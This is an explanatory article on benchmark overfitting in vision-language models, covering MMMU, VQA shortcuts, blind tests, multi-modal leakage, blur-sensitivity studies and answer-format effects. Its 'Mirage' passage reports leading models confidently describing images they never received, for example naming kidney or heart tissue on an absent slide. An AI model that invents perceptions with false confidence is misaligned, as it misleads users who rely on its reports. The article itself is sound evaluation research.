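# Benchmark overfitting in multimodal models: when higher test scores stop meaning better models

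## What a multimodal benchmark score measures, and what overfitting to it means

Benchmark overfitting occurs when a model's score rises on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, but the gain does not carry over to other tests of the same ability. It can affect any machine-learning system compared by score. Vision-language models (VLMs), also called multimodal large language models, take images or video together with text and answer in text. They are especially prone to overfitting because the wording of a question about a picture often gives away much of the answer. Researchers use VLM benchmark scores for more than ranking models. *Seeing without Looking* (Sun, 2026) lists data selection, hallucination mitigation, safety and faster inference among the lines of research that use benchmark accuracy as their main check.

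### The model and the test

Most VLMs start from a language model, and test material can enter at any stage of their training. In text pretraining, the language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text and picks up most of its factual knowledge. In image-text alignment, developers connect it to an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numerical vectors, and train the connection until the language model can use those vectors much as it uses words. In instruction tuning, the combined model learns to follow requests from many question-answer examples. BLIP-2, an open model from 2023, keeps its image encoder and language model frozen and trains a small set of queries between them; InstructBLIP starts from BLIP-2's parameters and adds instruction tuning. The pretraining text may include a web page with a benchmark's questions, and the instruction data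 may include thousands of examples phrased just like the test.

A benchmark item has an image, a question, usually a list of answer options, and a gold answer, which the benchmark's makers consider correct. A scoring rule compares the model's response with the gold answer, and the benchmark score is the average over all items.

MMMU, short for Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning, is a good example because almost every VLM developer has reported a score on it. About 50 university students gathered its 11,550 questions from textbooks, lecture materials and online sources (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023). The questions cover 30 college subjects, and the images range from charts and paintings to sheet music, chemical structures and medical scans. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice. The scoring script uses pattern-matching rules to extract the chosen option,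 number or phrase from the model's response. If it finds no valid answer, it picks an option at random for a multiple-choice question and marks the response wrong for an open one.

A raw percentage on MMMU means little without reference points. On the 900 validation questions, random choice scores 22.1%. GPT-4 scored 34.9% from the text alone, and GPT-4V, the version with vision, scored 56.8%. Ninety final-year students, who could consult textbooks but not search the internet, ranged from 76.2% to 88.6%. Vals AI, an evaluation company, has since found that leading models score slightly higher than the best human result, and has archived the benchmark.

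Benchmarks are usually divided into a training split that a model learns from, a validation split that its developers use to tune their choices, and a test split that supplies the final score. MMMU has no training split. It has 150 development questions to use as examples in a prompt, 900 validation questions and 10,500 test questions. The makers kept the test answers private and scored submissions on a server from December 2023 until they published the answers on 12 February 2026, according to the project's code repository, *MMMU Benchmark*. Well before then, some developers were already reporting final scores on the validation split. In the results that Yue and colleagues list, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o have a validation score from their developers but no test score.

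### How benchmark overfitting differs from the textbook kind

In statistics, a model overfits when its error on the training data is much lower than its error on fresh data from the same source. A test set can reveal this by supplying the fresh data. Benchmark overfitting concerns the test set itself. A model may do as well on unseen test items as on its training items, but part of its score can still come from quirks of the benchmark, which both sets share because they come from one source. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026), a robotics paper, uses "creeping overfitting" for the slow form, in which models adapt to a benchmark's quirks over the years.

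A lower score on a new test does not prove that this has happened. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two image-classification benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. They then split the difference in error between the old set S and the new set S′ into three terms:

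L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L is an error rate, and D and D′ are the populations of images from which the old test set S and the new test set S′ were drawn. L(S) − L(D), the adaptivity gap, comes from fitting models to the particular test images. L(D) − L(D′), the distribution gap, comes from a systematic difference between old and new images, such as harder pictures. L(D′) − L(S′) comes from chance in which new images were drawn.

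On ImageNet, accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points on the new test set, but the improvement from older to newer models carried over in full. PNASNet, the best model in the comparison, beat AlexNet, an early neural network, by 26.4 points on the old set (82.9% to 56.5%) and by 28.2 points on the new one (72.2% to 44.0%). The order of the models also barely changed, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images and thought adaptation to the old set was an unlikely cause.

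Benchmark overfitting is therefore defined by score gains, not absolute scores. It concerns the test-specific gain, which is the part of a score increase that disappears when the questions, images or answer format change but the ability tested stays the same. This gain was about zero for ImageNet classifiers, which learned from a separate training split. That result may not hold for VLMs, because they learn from web data that may include the test questions.

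### A gain as a sum of parts

Suppose that a new model scores six points more on MMMU than its predecessor. One can write the gain as a sum:

gain = transferable ability + format skill + learned shortcuts + memorised items + selection luck + sampling noise

- Transferable ability is what the makers of the benchmark set out to measure. The model reads diagrams better, say, or reasons better about them, and would do so on another test as well.
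- Format skill is fluency in the conventions of the test. Take a model that is right on 60% of four-option questions but words one answer in ten so that the scoring script cannot read it. Random picks replace those answers, at a cost of about 3.5 points, and a little training on answer style would win the points back.
- Learned shortcuts are patterns that let the model answer a visual question correctly without using the image.
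- Memorised items are test questions, answers or images that the model met in training, a problem known as contamination.
- Selection luck enters when developers try many versions of a model and publish the one that happened to score best.
- Sampling noise comes from the draw of the questions. Another 900 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score.

The parts other than the first are not all faults. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examine practices that use knowledge about the evaluation tasks at training time. They do not regard these practices as malpractice, unlike training on the test data, but they show that the practices distort comparisons between language models. Format skill helps a user who needs short, well-formed answers, but it is a mistake to read the higher score it produces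 as better visual perception.

Adding the parts together is also a simplification, because they interact. If a model can read an answer off a chart and has also memorised it, removing either source leaves the answer correct, so removing them one at a time makes both seem to contribute nothing. Other parts raise the score only in combination. For example, a memorised answer earns nothing if the model cannot state it in a form that the scoring script accepts. Because of these interactions, no single test measures all the parts. Testing without the image gives a score that still mixes shortcuts with memorised answers. New questions rule out memorised answers, but they may also be harder, so a lower score may partly reflect the distribution gap.

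### Sampling noise

Sampling noise is the one part with a simple formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. If each answer is simply right or wrong, a model with accuracy p on n questions has a standard error of

SE = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors either side. For a model that scores 70% on MMMU's 900 validation questions, this gives sqrt(0.7 × 0.3/900) = 0.015, or 1.5 points, so the interval runs about 3 points either side, from 67% to 73%. On the 10,500 test questions the same score would have an interval of only 0.9 points either side.

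The difference between two models' scores carries the uncertainty of both. If both score near 70% on the validation set, the standard error of the difference is sqrt(1.5² + 1.5²), about 2.2 points, and a gap must exceed roughly 4 points to be distinguishable from noise. Miller recommends a more precise method, comparing the models question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and if the two models' per-question scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.5 points and the threshold to about 3. Gaps on published leaderboards are often smaller than even that. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, re-analyses one public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not statistically significant.

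The simple formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups, such as several about one image or passage. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage.

The formula also holds only if the model is independent of the questions, and benchmark overfitting means that it is not. A model that had memorised most of MMMU's validation answers might score 95%, with an interval of 1.4 points either side. That narrow interval would have nothing to do with the model's ability on college problems.

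### Shortcuts in the VQA benchmarks

Researchers found learned shortcuts early in visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a free-form question about a picture. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs, with ten human answers to each question. A response earns full credit if at least three of the ten people gave it, and partial credit if one or two did. The researchers also trained a version of their main model that received only the question. It scored 50.4%, only 7.4 points below the 57.8% scored by the version that also received the image.

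People who answered without seeing the picture reached only 40.8% on another part of the same test set, so common sense does not account for the network's 50.4%. Unlike them, the network had trained on the dataset and learned which answers, in which wording, tended to follow which question openings. It had not overfitted in the textbook sense, since it scored this well on questions that were not in its training data. The dataset's designers had withheld part of the test set, called test-reserve, to expose methods that did suspiciously well on the public part. A shortcut of this kind passes that check because the same regularities hold in the reserve.

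Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, traced some of the regularities to how people wrote the questions. They wrote them while looking at the picture, and people seldom ask whether there is a clock tower unless they can see one. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, and "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is".

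VQA v2 addressed this with balanced pairs. For each question, a worker looked at 24 photographs similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both photographs, so it must get at least one wrong. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, since it is hard to find, for example, a banana that is not yellow. MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, scored 60.4% on the old validation questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones. A question-only model trained on the balanced data still reached 43.0%.

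One reason is that training and test questions in VQA v2 still had similar answer distributions, so answer patterns learned in training also helped on the test. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this similarity. They grouped the questions by opening words and gold answer, then put each whole group into either training or test. In their re-split of the original VQA data, the most common answer to "What sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. They named the new splits VQA-CP, for "changing priors". On the version built from VQA v2, MCB scored 36.3%, against 59.7% on the ordinary split. The 23-point drop overstates how much of the original score came from shortcuts, because the patterns learned in training lead to wrong answers on the VQA-CP test instead of just being unhelpful.

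That reversal itself became a shortcut. VQA-CP had no official validation split, and Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that almost all published methods had been tuned on the test set. They then built a deliberately useless method that ignored the image. It used the question's opening words to find how often each answer had followed them in training, then guessed at random with those frequencies inverted, so that rare answers became likely. It scored 83% on yes/no questions, better than every published method in their comparison, but 55% on held-out questions with the training distribution. Two parts of the sum reinforced each other here, because choosing versions by their test score favours those that invert the training answer frequencies, even if their designers never intended it.

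### A flawed benchmark and a fitted model

The VQA story combines two faults that need different remedies. A flawed benchmark gives misleading scores for every model, whatever its developers did, while fitting a model to a benchmark makes that model's score misleading. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a closely related distinction between training failures, in which biased training data keeps a model from generalising, and evaluation failures, in which the test set contains patterns that a model can exploit.

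MMMU has flaws that model developers did not cause. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) audited MMMU and 17 other benchmarks, 23,250 items in all. Five models that saw only the text averaged 51.2% on MMMU. Across all 18 benchmarks, 49.7% of items were so easy that 12 models, from lightweight to flagship, answered them correctly more than 90% of the time on average. All 12 models failed another 695 items, and human checkers found that 27.8% of those were defective, with wrong gold answers, ambiguous wording or unreliable scoring.

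Flaws like these can distort scores while leaving the ranking of models mostly intact. When Yuan and colleagues removed the suspect items, more than two thirds of the pool, average scores fell by 20.3%, but the order of 27 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98). Those models ranged from small open systems to the strongest commercial ones, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether models with similar scores kept their order. Overfitting distorts the ranking itself, because it raises the fitted model's score without raising its competitors' scores.

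A flaw in a benchmark often creates an opportunity for overfitting, as the reversed answers in VQA-CP did, and both may inflate the same score. Repairing the questions corrects the scores of all models at once. Finding out whether a particular model is overfitted to those questions requires testing it on different ones and comparing its gain there with other models' gains.

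## Score gains that do not need the image

A VLM writes its answers with a language model, so a better language model can raise its score on a visual benchmark even if its vision stays the same. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (Chen, Li et al., 2024) gives two examples of benchmark questions that need no picture: "What is the capital of Nebraska?" and one that asks for the shape of "the round dirt circle". Most cases are less obvious. A medical question may describe the patient so fully that a model with more medical knowledge can name the disease without the scan, and a model that reasons better can rule out more of the wrong options.

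To separate such gains from better vision, researchers score a model twice, with the images and without them. The score without images is the blind score, and the difference between the two scores is the vision-blind gap. A gain from one model to the next therefore splits into two parts:

gain with images = change in blind score + change in vision-blind gap

Chen and colleagues report MMMU scores for two sizes of Yi-VL, an open VLM, and most of the larger model's advantage remained when the images were removed. With images, the larger model scored 43.2% and the smaller one 38.4%, a difference of 4.8 points. Without images, they scored 37.3% and 33.1%, a difference of 4.2 points. A 4.8-point difference on 900 questions is barely larger than sampling noise, so the exact share of the gain that depends on the images is uncertain, but these results give no reason to think that the larger model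 is better at interpreting images.

GPT-4V, by contrast, made a gain that depended on the images. Its score on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions that Chen and colleagues chose because most text-only models failed them, rose from 46.1% to 57.1% when it received the images at higher resolution. Resolution cannot affect a text-only score, so the whole 11-point gain widened the gap between its scores with and without images.

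### Running a blind test

A careful blind test goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the benchmark with its images and record the score.
2. Remove the images, but keep the questions, answer options, instructions and scoring rule. Most models accept the text alone. GeminiPro-Vision and CogVLM-Chat did not, so Chen and colleagues gave them plain grey pictures.
3. Decide whether the prompt will mention that the image is missing, and report the wording.
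4. Run the questions again and count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong answers.
5. Work out what random guessing would score under the same rule.
6. If possible, give the same text to the language model from which the VLM was built.

Refusals can badly distort a model's score when it answers without images. Qwen1.5-72B, a text-only model, scored 21.4% on MMMU when Chen and colleagues asked it the questions directly, slightly below random choice. When they added two worked examples to the prompt, which reduced refusals and showed the expected answer format, it scored 42.4%. This was higher than the scores of 10 of the 16 VLMs in the comparison, all of which were given the images.

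A model that refuses to answer questions without the image also gets a larger vision-blind gap than one that guesses. GPT-4V scored 13.5% on MMStar without images, below the 24.6% for random choice, probably because it declined to answer many questions. Its gap at high resolution was 43.6 points, but would have been 32.5 if it had guessed at random.

The guessing baseline depends on the question type and the scoring rule, as a recent benchmark of Polish language and culture illustrates. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, present each multiple-choice question several times with the options rotated, and give credit only if the model is right every time. This brings the score for random guessing close to zero. The strongest model they tested, Qwen3.5-397B in its reasoning mode, had these results:

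| Question type | With images | Blind | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 65.9% | 29.1% | 0.4% |
| Yes/no | 83.9% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Open-ended | 64.5% | 12.1% | 0.0% |

The yes/no questions have the highest blind score, but it is only 4 points above the 50% expected from guessing. The 29.1% on multiple choice is much stronger evidence that the text reveals answers. Averaged over the three question types, six model configurations scored 18% to 32% blind and 58% to 71% with images, compared with 16.8% for guessing. The gap between the blind and with-image scores is wide partly because the makers had rewritten or dropped questions that models could answer without the image.

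Kołos and colleagues also ran the reverse test, giving the models the image and the options but no question. The models still answered 40% to 56% of the multiple-choice items correctly in every rotation. Often only one option fitted the picture, a weakness that a blind test cannot detect.

### Multi-modal gain and multi-modal leakage

Chen and colleagues turned the blind test into two metrics. Let S_v be a VLM's score with images, S_wv its score without them, and S_t the score of its underlying language model before any multimodal training. Then

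MG = S_v − S_wv

ML = max(0, S_wv − S_t)

Multi-modal gain (MG) is another name for the vision-blind gap. Multi-modal leakage (ML) is how much multimodal training raised the blind score, or zero if training lowered it, as sometimes happens. Chen and colleagues interpret a high ML as a sign that the multimodal training data contained benchmark items.

Their most striking case is Sphinx-X-MoE, an open VLM built on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. It scored 44.8% on MMMU with images and 43.6% without, while Mixtral scored 25.7%. The images therefore added 1.2 points (the multi-modal gain), and the other 17.9 points of improvement over Mixtral came without them (the leakage). Anyone who compared only the 44.8% with the 25.7% would have wrongly attributed the whole 19.1-point improvement to the addition of vision.

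It is less clear that the 17.9 points came from leaked questions. Chen and colleagues tested the language models both with and without worked examples, but calculated leakage (ML) from the scores without them. Mixtral scored 35.1% with two examples, which would reduce the leakage to 8.5 points. The drop is larger for Monkey-Chat, a VLM built on Qwen-7B. Monkey-Chat scored 32.4% without images, while Qwen-7B scored 19.8% without examples and 30.6% with them, so the leakage would fall from 12.6 points to 1.8. Averaged over six benchmarks, both models' leakage would fall from about 14 points to 4 or 5.

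Much of the measured leakage was therefore probably format skill, since multimodal training also teaches a model to pick an option instead of refusing or rambling. The comparison with worked examples may understate the leakage, because the VLMs received none and the examples could have taught the language models more than the format. The rest could be memorised items or ordinary knowledge from the instruction data, and ML does not separate the two.

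The multi-modal gain also varied greatly between benchmarks. Averaged over the 16 VLMs, it was 5.8 points on MMMU, 10.3 on AI2D (questions about science diagrams) and 50.1 on MMBench (a general test of perception and reasoning). Chen and colleagues suggest that the models' training data overlapped more with MMBench. A simpler explanation is that MMBench questions are hard to answer from the text, since none of the 22 text-only models scored above 21.1% on them. On a benchmark like MMMU, the images added only a few points to what the VLMs already scored from the text, so a difference of several points between two models was weak evidence of a difference in their vision.

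### Blind scores in 2026

Scores on MMMU without the images have risen. GPT-4 scored 34.9% in 2023, GPT-4 Turbo scored about 42% in the tests by Chen and colleagues, and the five text-only inspectors in the audit by Yuan and colleagues averaged 51.2%. Most of these inspectors were small, cheap models such as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each answered every question eight times, which reduced the effect of lucky guesses. Their highest average on any of the audit's 18 benchmarks was 66.7%, on AI2D. Across all 18, they answered 40.7% of the items correctly more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time if the item was a yes/no question.

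Part of the 16-point rise may come from differences in the studies' prompts or from memorised questions, since MMMU has been public since 2023. Either way, a developer who replaced the language model in a 2023 VLM with a current one could expect a higher MMMU score without changing the vision component.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of late 2025. It also studied the "mirage effect", in which a model describes visual input it never received, with no sign of doubt. Given 200 questions about absent images, a range of models answered confidently more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide that did not exist, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The 60% figure is a loose measure of invented images, because GPT-5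 graded the responses only on whether they admitted to a missing image or to uncertainty. A confident one-word answer therefore also counted as a mirage.

For the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues define

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

They calculated it on six benchmarks: MMMU-Pro, a harder revision of MMMU; the video benchmarks Video-MMMU and Video-MME; and VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which cover radiology, microscopy and general medicine. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

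### Allowing for chance

The mirage score is a ratio of raw accuracies, so lucky guesses raise it. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions with images and guesses at random without them. Its blind score is 25%, and its mirage score is 25/80, or 31%, even though it learned nothing from the text. If the questions were yes/no, its mirage score would be 50/80, or 62.5%. All the VQA-RAD questions in this study were yes/no, which helps explain why the medical benchmarks had such high mirage scores.

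Subtracting the chance level c from both scores removes this effect:

corrected share = (blind score − c) / (score with images − c)

Asadi and colleagues report enough detail to calculate this for three models on three benchmarks. The table uses a chance level of 25% for MMMU-Pro, which they ran with four options per question, and 20% for the other two, which have five options per question.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Blind | Mirage score | Corrected share |
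|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
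| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.2% | 47% | 25% |

The finding still holds after the correction, but it is weaker. The models could have earned between a quarter and two thirds of their above-chance score from the text alone. That is a lot, particularly for MMMU-Pro, which had already removed questions that text-only models could solve.

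Images added 39.9 points to Gemini 3 Pro's blind score of 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM, and 36.6 points to its blind score of 32.2% on MicroVQA. These results contradict the claim by Asadi and colleagues that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, the blind accuracy was larger than the accuracy the images added.

The two Gemini models also show why claimed gains should be reported with blind scores. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the MMMU-Pro score with images rose by 13 points while the blind score fell by 5, so better guessing from the text does not explain the improvement. The other two benchmarks show the same pattern. The blind scores may have fallen partly because the newer model more often declines to answer without an image, but that would not explain the higher scores with images. The obvious candidate is that the newer model uses the images better.

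### Telling the model that the image is missing

The wording of the prompt also affects the blind score. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images, using two different prompts. The first told it to answer from the image and did not mention that there was none. The second added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks they tried. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with the first prompt in 23, lower in 5 and equal in 2. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the wording made no difference.

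Asadi and colleagues infer that a model uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if it had an image, but not when it is told to guess. This is possible, but the comparison covers only one model, and more ordinary explanations also fit. For instance, a model told to guess may reason less carefully, and only the second prompt asked for a written reason. The researchers themselves call their account of the mechanism inferential.

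Benchmark makers often look for questions that need no image by asking a model to guess the answers without one. Under any of these explanations, this method will miss some questions that the model would get right if nobody mentioned the missing image.

The prompts in the study also named the benchmark, with phrases such as "questions from the MicroVQA dataset". In a separate test with Gemini 3 Pro, naming the benchmark raised accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, so the blind scores in the table are probably a little higher than a neutral prompt would give. Asadi and colleagues showed with chest X-rays that a model trained on a benchmark's own questions can do even better without the images, so the blind scores are not an upper limit on what a model can achieve from the text alone.

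### Changing the image instead of removing it

If a model answers a question correctly without the image, the text was enough for that question, but the model may still use the image when it has one. To test whether it does, researchers alter the image and see whether the answer changes.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurs only the part of the image that the question is about. If the question is whether there is a spoon, one program picks out the word "spoon", a second finds the most likely spoon in the image, and a third traces its outline for blurring. Zhang then compares the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words before and after the blur:

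VSI(x, q; f) = KL( f(· | x, q) ‖ f(· | x_σ, q) )

Here x is the image, x_σ the blurred version, q the question and f the model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. Zhang calls the result the Visual Sensitivity Index and treats a value below 0.05 as insensitive.

The experiment tested six open models on three benchmarks. POPE has questions about whether an object is in a picture, MMVP tests basic visual features, and HallusionBench includes many charts and illusions. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 40% and 97% of the samples were insensitive. The same samples tended to be insensitive across models (an average rank correlation of 0.40), which suggests that the questions and images are part of the cause.

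The figures of 40% to 97% do not measure how often the models ignored the whole image. Zhang also blurred entire images for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 200 samples. Only 6% were insensitive to this, compared with 41.5% when the blur covered just the relevant region. The model nearly always responded to the image in some way, and may have found the answer in the area around the blurred object.

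The choice of region to blur is another problem. When the right answer is "no", the object asked about is not in the image, yet the detection program found something to blur in more than 97% of POPE samples. In those cases, an unchanged "no" is correct. HallusionBench had the highest rates of insensitivity, but Zhang notes that blurring one region works poorly on charts.

To locate the failure, Zhang took 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive and trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's image encoder. The classifier distinguished blurred images from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' most likely next word changed on only 2% to 11% of the samples. Zhang concludes that the encoder's output reflects the change but the language model does not use it. The evidence for this is modest, because guessing would already give 50% accuracy and detecting blur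 is easier than preserving the detail needed for the answer.

Insensitivity did not reliably predict wrong answers either. With Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, the least sensitive fifth of samples had an error rate of 10.5%, and the most sensitive fifth had no errors. On MMVP, the least sensitive fifth had the lower error rate, 15% compared with 25% for the most sensitive fifth.

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blur the whole image in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects disappear. An answer counts as unchanged only if it stays the same at every step. This rule excludes many coincidences, because a model that guessed independently at each step on a yes/no question would match its original answer all seven times less than 1% of the time. Across twelve benchmarks, 32.2% of answers never changed for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7% for its 7B version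 and 48.1% for LLaVA-v1.6-7B. Counting only the last step would raise these figures to 49.2%, 45.2% and 57.6%.

On RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur. But about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that benchmark scores include credit for answers that do not depend on the blurred detail.

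Real models do not guess independently, though, and a default answer could produce the same pattern. A model could look carefully at every clear picture but say "no" whenever it cannot make out the object. All of its original "no" answers would stay the same when the images were blurred, and most would be correct. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that an unchanged answer can be justified if enough evidence remains in the image. Little evidence remained in the most blurred images, on which the three models scored 34% to 37% over all the questions, compared with 34% to 38% on the text alone.

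A better test changes the image so that the correct answer changes too. Zhou and colleagues did this with 197 pairs of pictures from VLMBias, a dataset in which familiar things have an unexpected number of parts, such as an ostrich with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 normal pictures it got right, it gave the same answer for the edited version. Those repeated answers are wrong, so they can't be justified as sensible defaults or by evidence left in the image.

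The correct count was still often present inside the model. Zhou and colleagues trained small networks to read a count from each layer of the language model. In 49.8% of the cases where the 3B model gave the familiar number, and 62.5% for the 7B model, a middle layer had pointed to the true number before later layers overrode it. These pictures were made to contradict strong expectations, and the models are small, so the results cannot show how often a leading model ignores the image on an ordinary benchmark. The expected answer is usually right there, so a model that falls back on it loses few points.

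## Learning the question style and answer format

Format skill, or familiarity with a test's conventions, can raise a model's score even if its vision stays the same. The blind test cannot isolate this skill, because a model that learns to reply with only the option letter may score higher both with and without the image.

### What the scoring rules reward

The strictest common rule is exact match, which compares the response with the gold answer as text, usually after removing capitals, punctuation and words such as "the". Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, work through a case in which the gold answer is "positive" and the model writes "the movie review is positive". Exact match gives this response 0. Recall, the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the response, is 1. Precision, the share of the response's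 words that appear in the gold answer, is 1/4 once the rule has dropped "the". The F1 score, which combines the two, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.4

One correct judgment can therefore earn nothing, 0.4 or full marks, depending on the metric.

Option-letter rules can be just as strict. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) reports that the official scoring programs for two video benchmarks, QBench-Video and EgoSchema, mark a correct answer wrong if it contains anything besides the option letter. Yes/no scoring leaves less room for formatting mistakes, but scores can depend heavily on a model's default answer. A model that says "yes" whenever it is unsure gets those questions right only when the correct answer is "yes".

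On VQA v2, small models outscored much larger ones under strict scoring. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) compares GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which scored 77.2 and 77.8, with two small models that were fine-tuned partly on VQA v2 data. MM1-3B-Chat scored 82.0, and moondream2, with 1.9 billion parameters, scored 79.4. The large models scored lower even when the prompt clearly asked for short answers.

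Moondream2 probably did not understand photographs better than GPT-4V. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o, a later model, was graded under the official VQA v2 scoring rule, about 66% of the responses marked wrong were scoring failures. If such failures caused even a quarter of GPT-4V's lost points, its true score would have been higher than MM1-3B-Chat's. But training on VQA v2 also teaches a model which answers are common, so format may not explain the small models' whole lead.

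### LLaVA-1.5's format ablation

Instruction tuning teaches a model an answer format because every training example contains one. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can matter. The team turned LLaVA, an early open VLM, into LLaVA-1.5 one change at a time and tracked three benchmarks: MME, which has yes/no questions about perception; GQA, which requires short answers about photographs; and MM-Vet, on which GPT-4 grades conversational answers.

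| Model | MME | GQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 809.6 | not reported | 25.5 |
| + VQA v2 training data | 1197.0 | 47.0 | 27.7 |
| + format prompt | 1323.8 | 46.8 | 26.3 |

The MME perception score is the sum of ten subtask scores, with a maximum of 2,000. Each image comes with one question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". A subtask's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both answers correct. Random guessing earns 50 + 25 points per subtask, or 750 in total, and always answering "yes" earns 500.

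LLaVA's MME score of 809.6 was therefore only slightly better than guessing. Yet on MM-Vet it scored about the same as the 14-billion-parameter InstructBLIP (25.5 against 25.6), which scored 1212.8 on MME. Liu and colleagues note that LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions because its training data had too few such questions.

Adding VQA v2 raised the MME score by 387.4 points. The model saw many more questions about photographs, which may have improved its perception, but it also saw many yes/no questions for which "no" was correct. Its MM-Vet score rose by 2.2 points, so some of the improvement may be real.

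The next step is easier to interpret because it added no images or questions. Liu and colleagues appended one sentence to the VQA questions: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." MME rose by another 126.8 points, a quarter of the total gain, while GQA fell by 0.2 and MM-Vet by 1.4. MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so its drop is well within sampling noise, but neither result is evidence of better vision. The model probably gained nothing on GQA because training on VQA v2 had already taught it to give short answers to open questions.

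A later step had almost the opposite effect. Replacing the 7-billion language model with a 13-billion-parameter one raised MM-Vet from 31.1 to 36.1 but MME by only 20.6 points. A developer who looked only at MME would have concluded that the one-sentence prompt was the more valuable change.

LLaVA-1.5's evaluation prompts closely matched its training prompts. It trained on multiple-choice questions that ended with an instruction to give the option's letter directly, and received the same instruction on MMBench, ScienceQA and SEED-Bench. Developers can justify this because a model needs to be told what kind of answer the scorer will accept. In VizWiz, a set of visual questions from blind and partially sighted people, the expected response to some questions is the word "unanswerable". When the prompt told LLaVA-1.5 to use that word if the image did not contain enough information, its accuracy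 on those questions rose from 11.1% to 67.8%. The figure excludes answerable questions, so it does not show whether the instruction also made the model wrongly label more of those "unanswerable".

### When the short form takes over

Training a model on short answers can make it worse at conversation. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks InstructBLIP whether a picture is unusual and requests a detailed explanation, but the model replies only "yes". This answer would get full marks on a yes/no benchmark.

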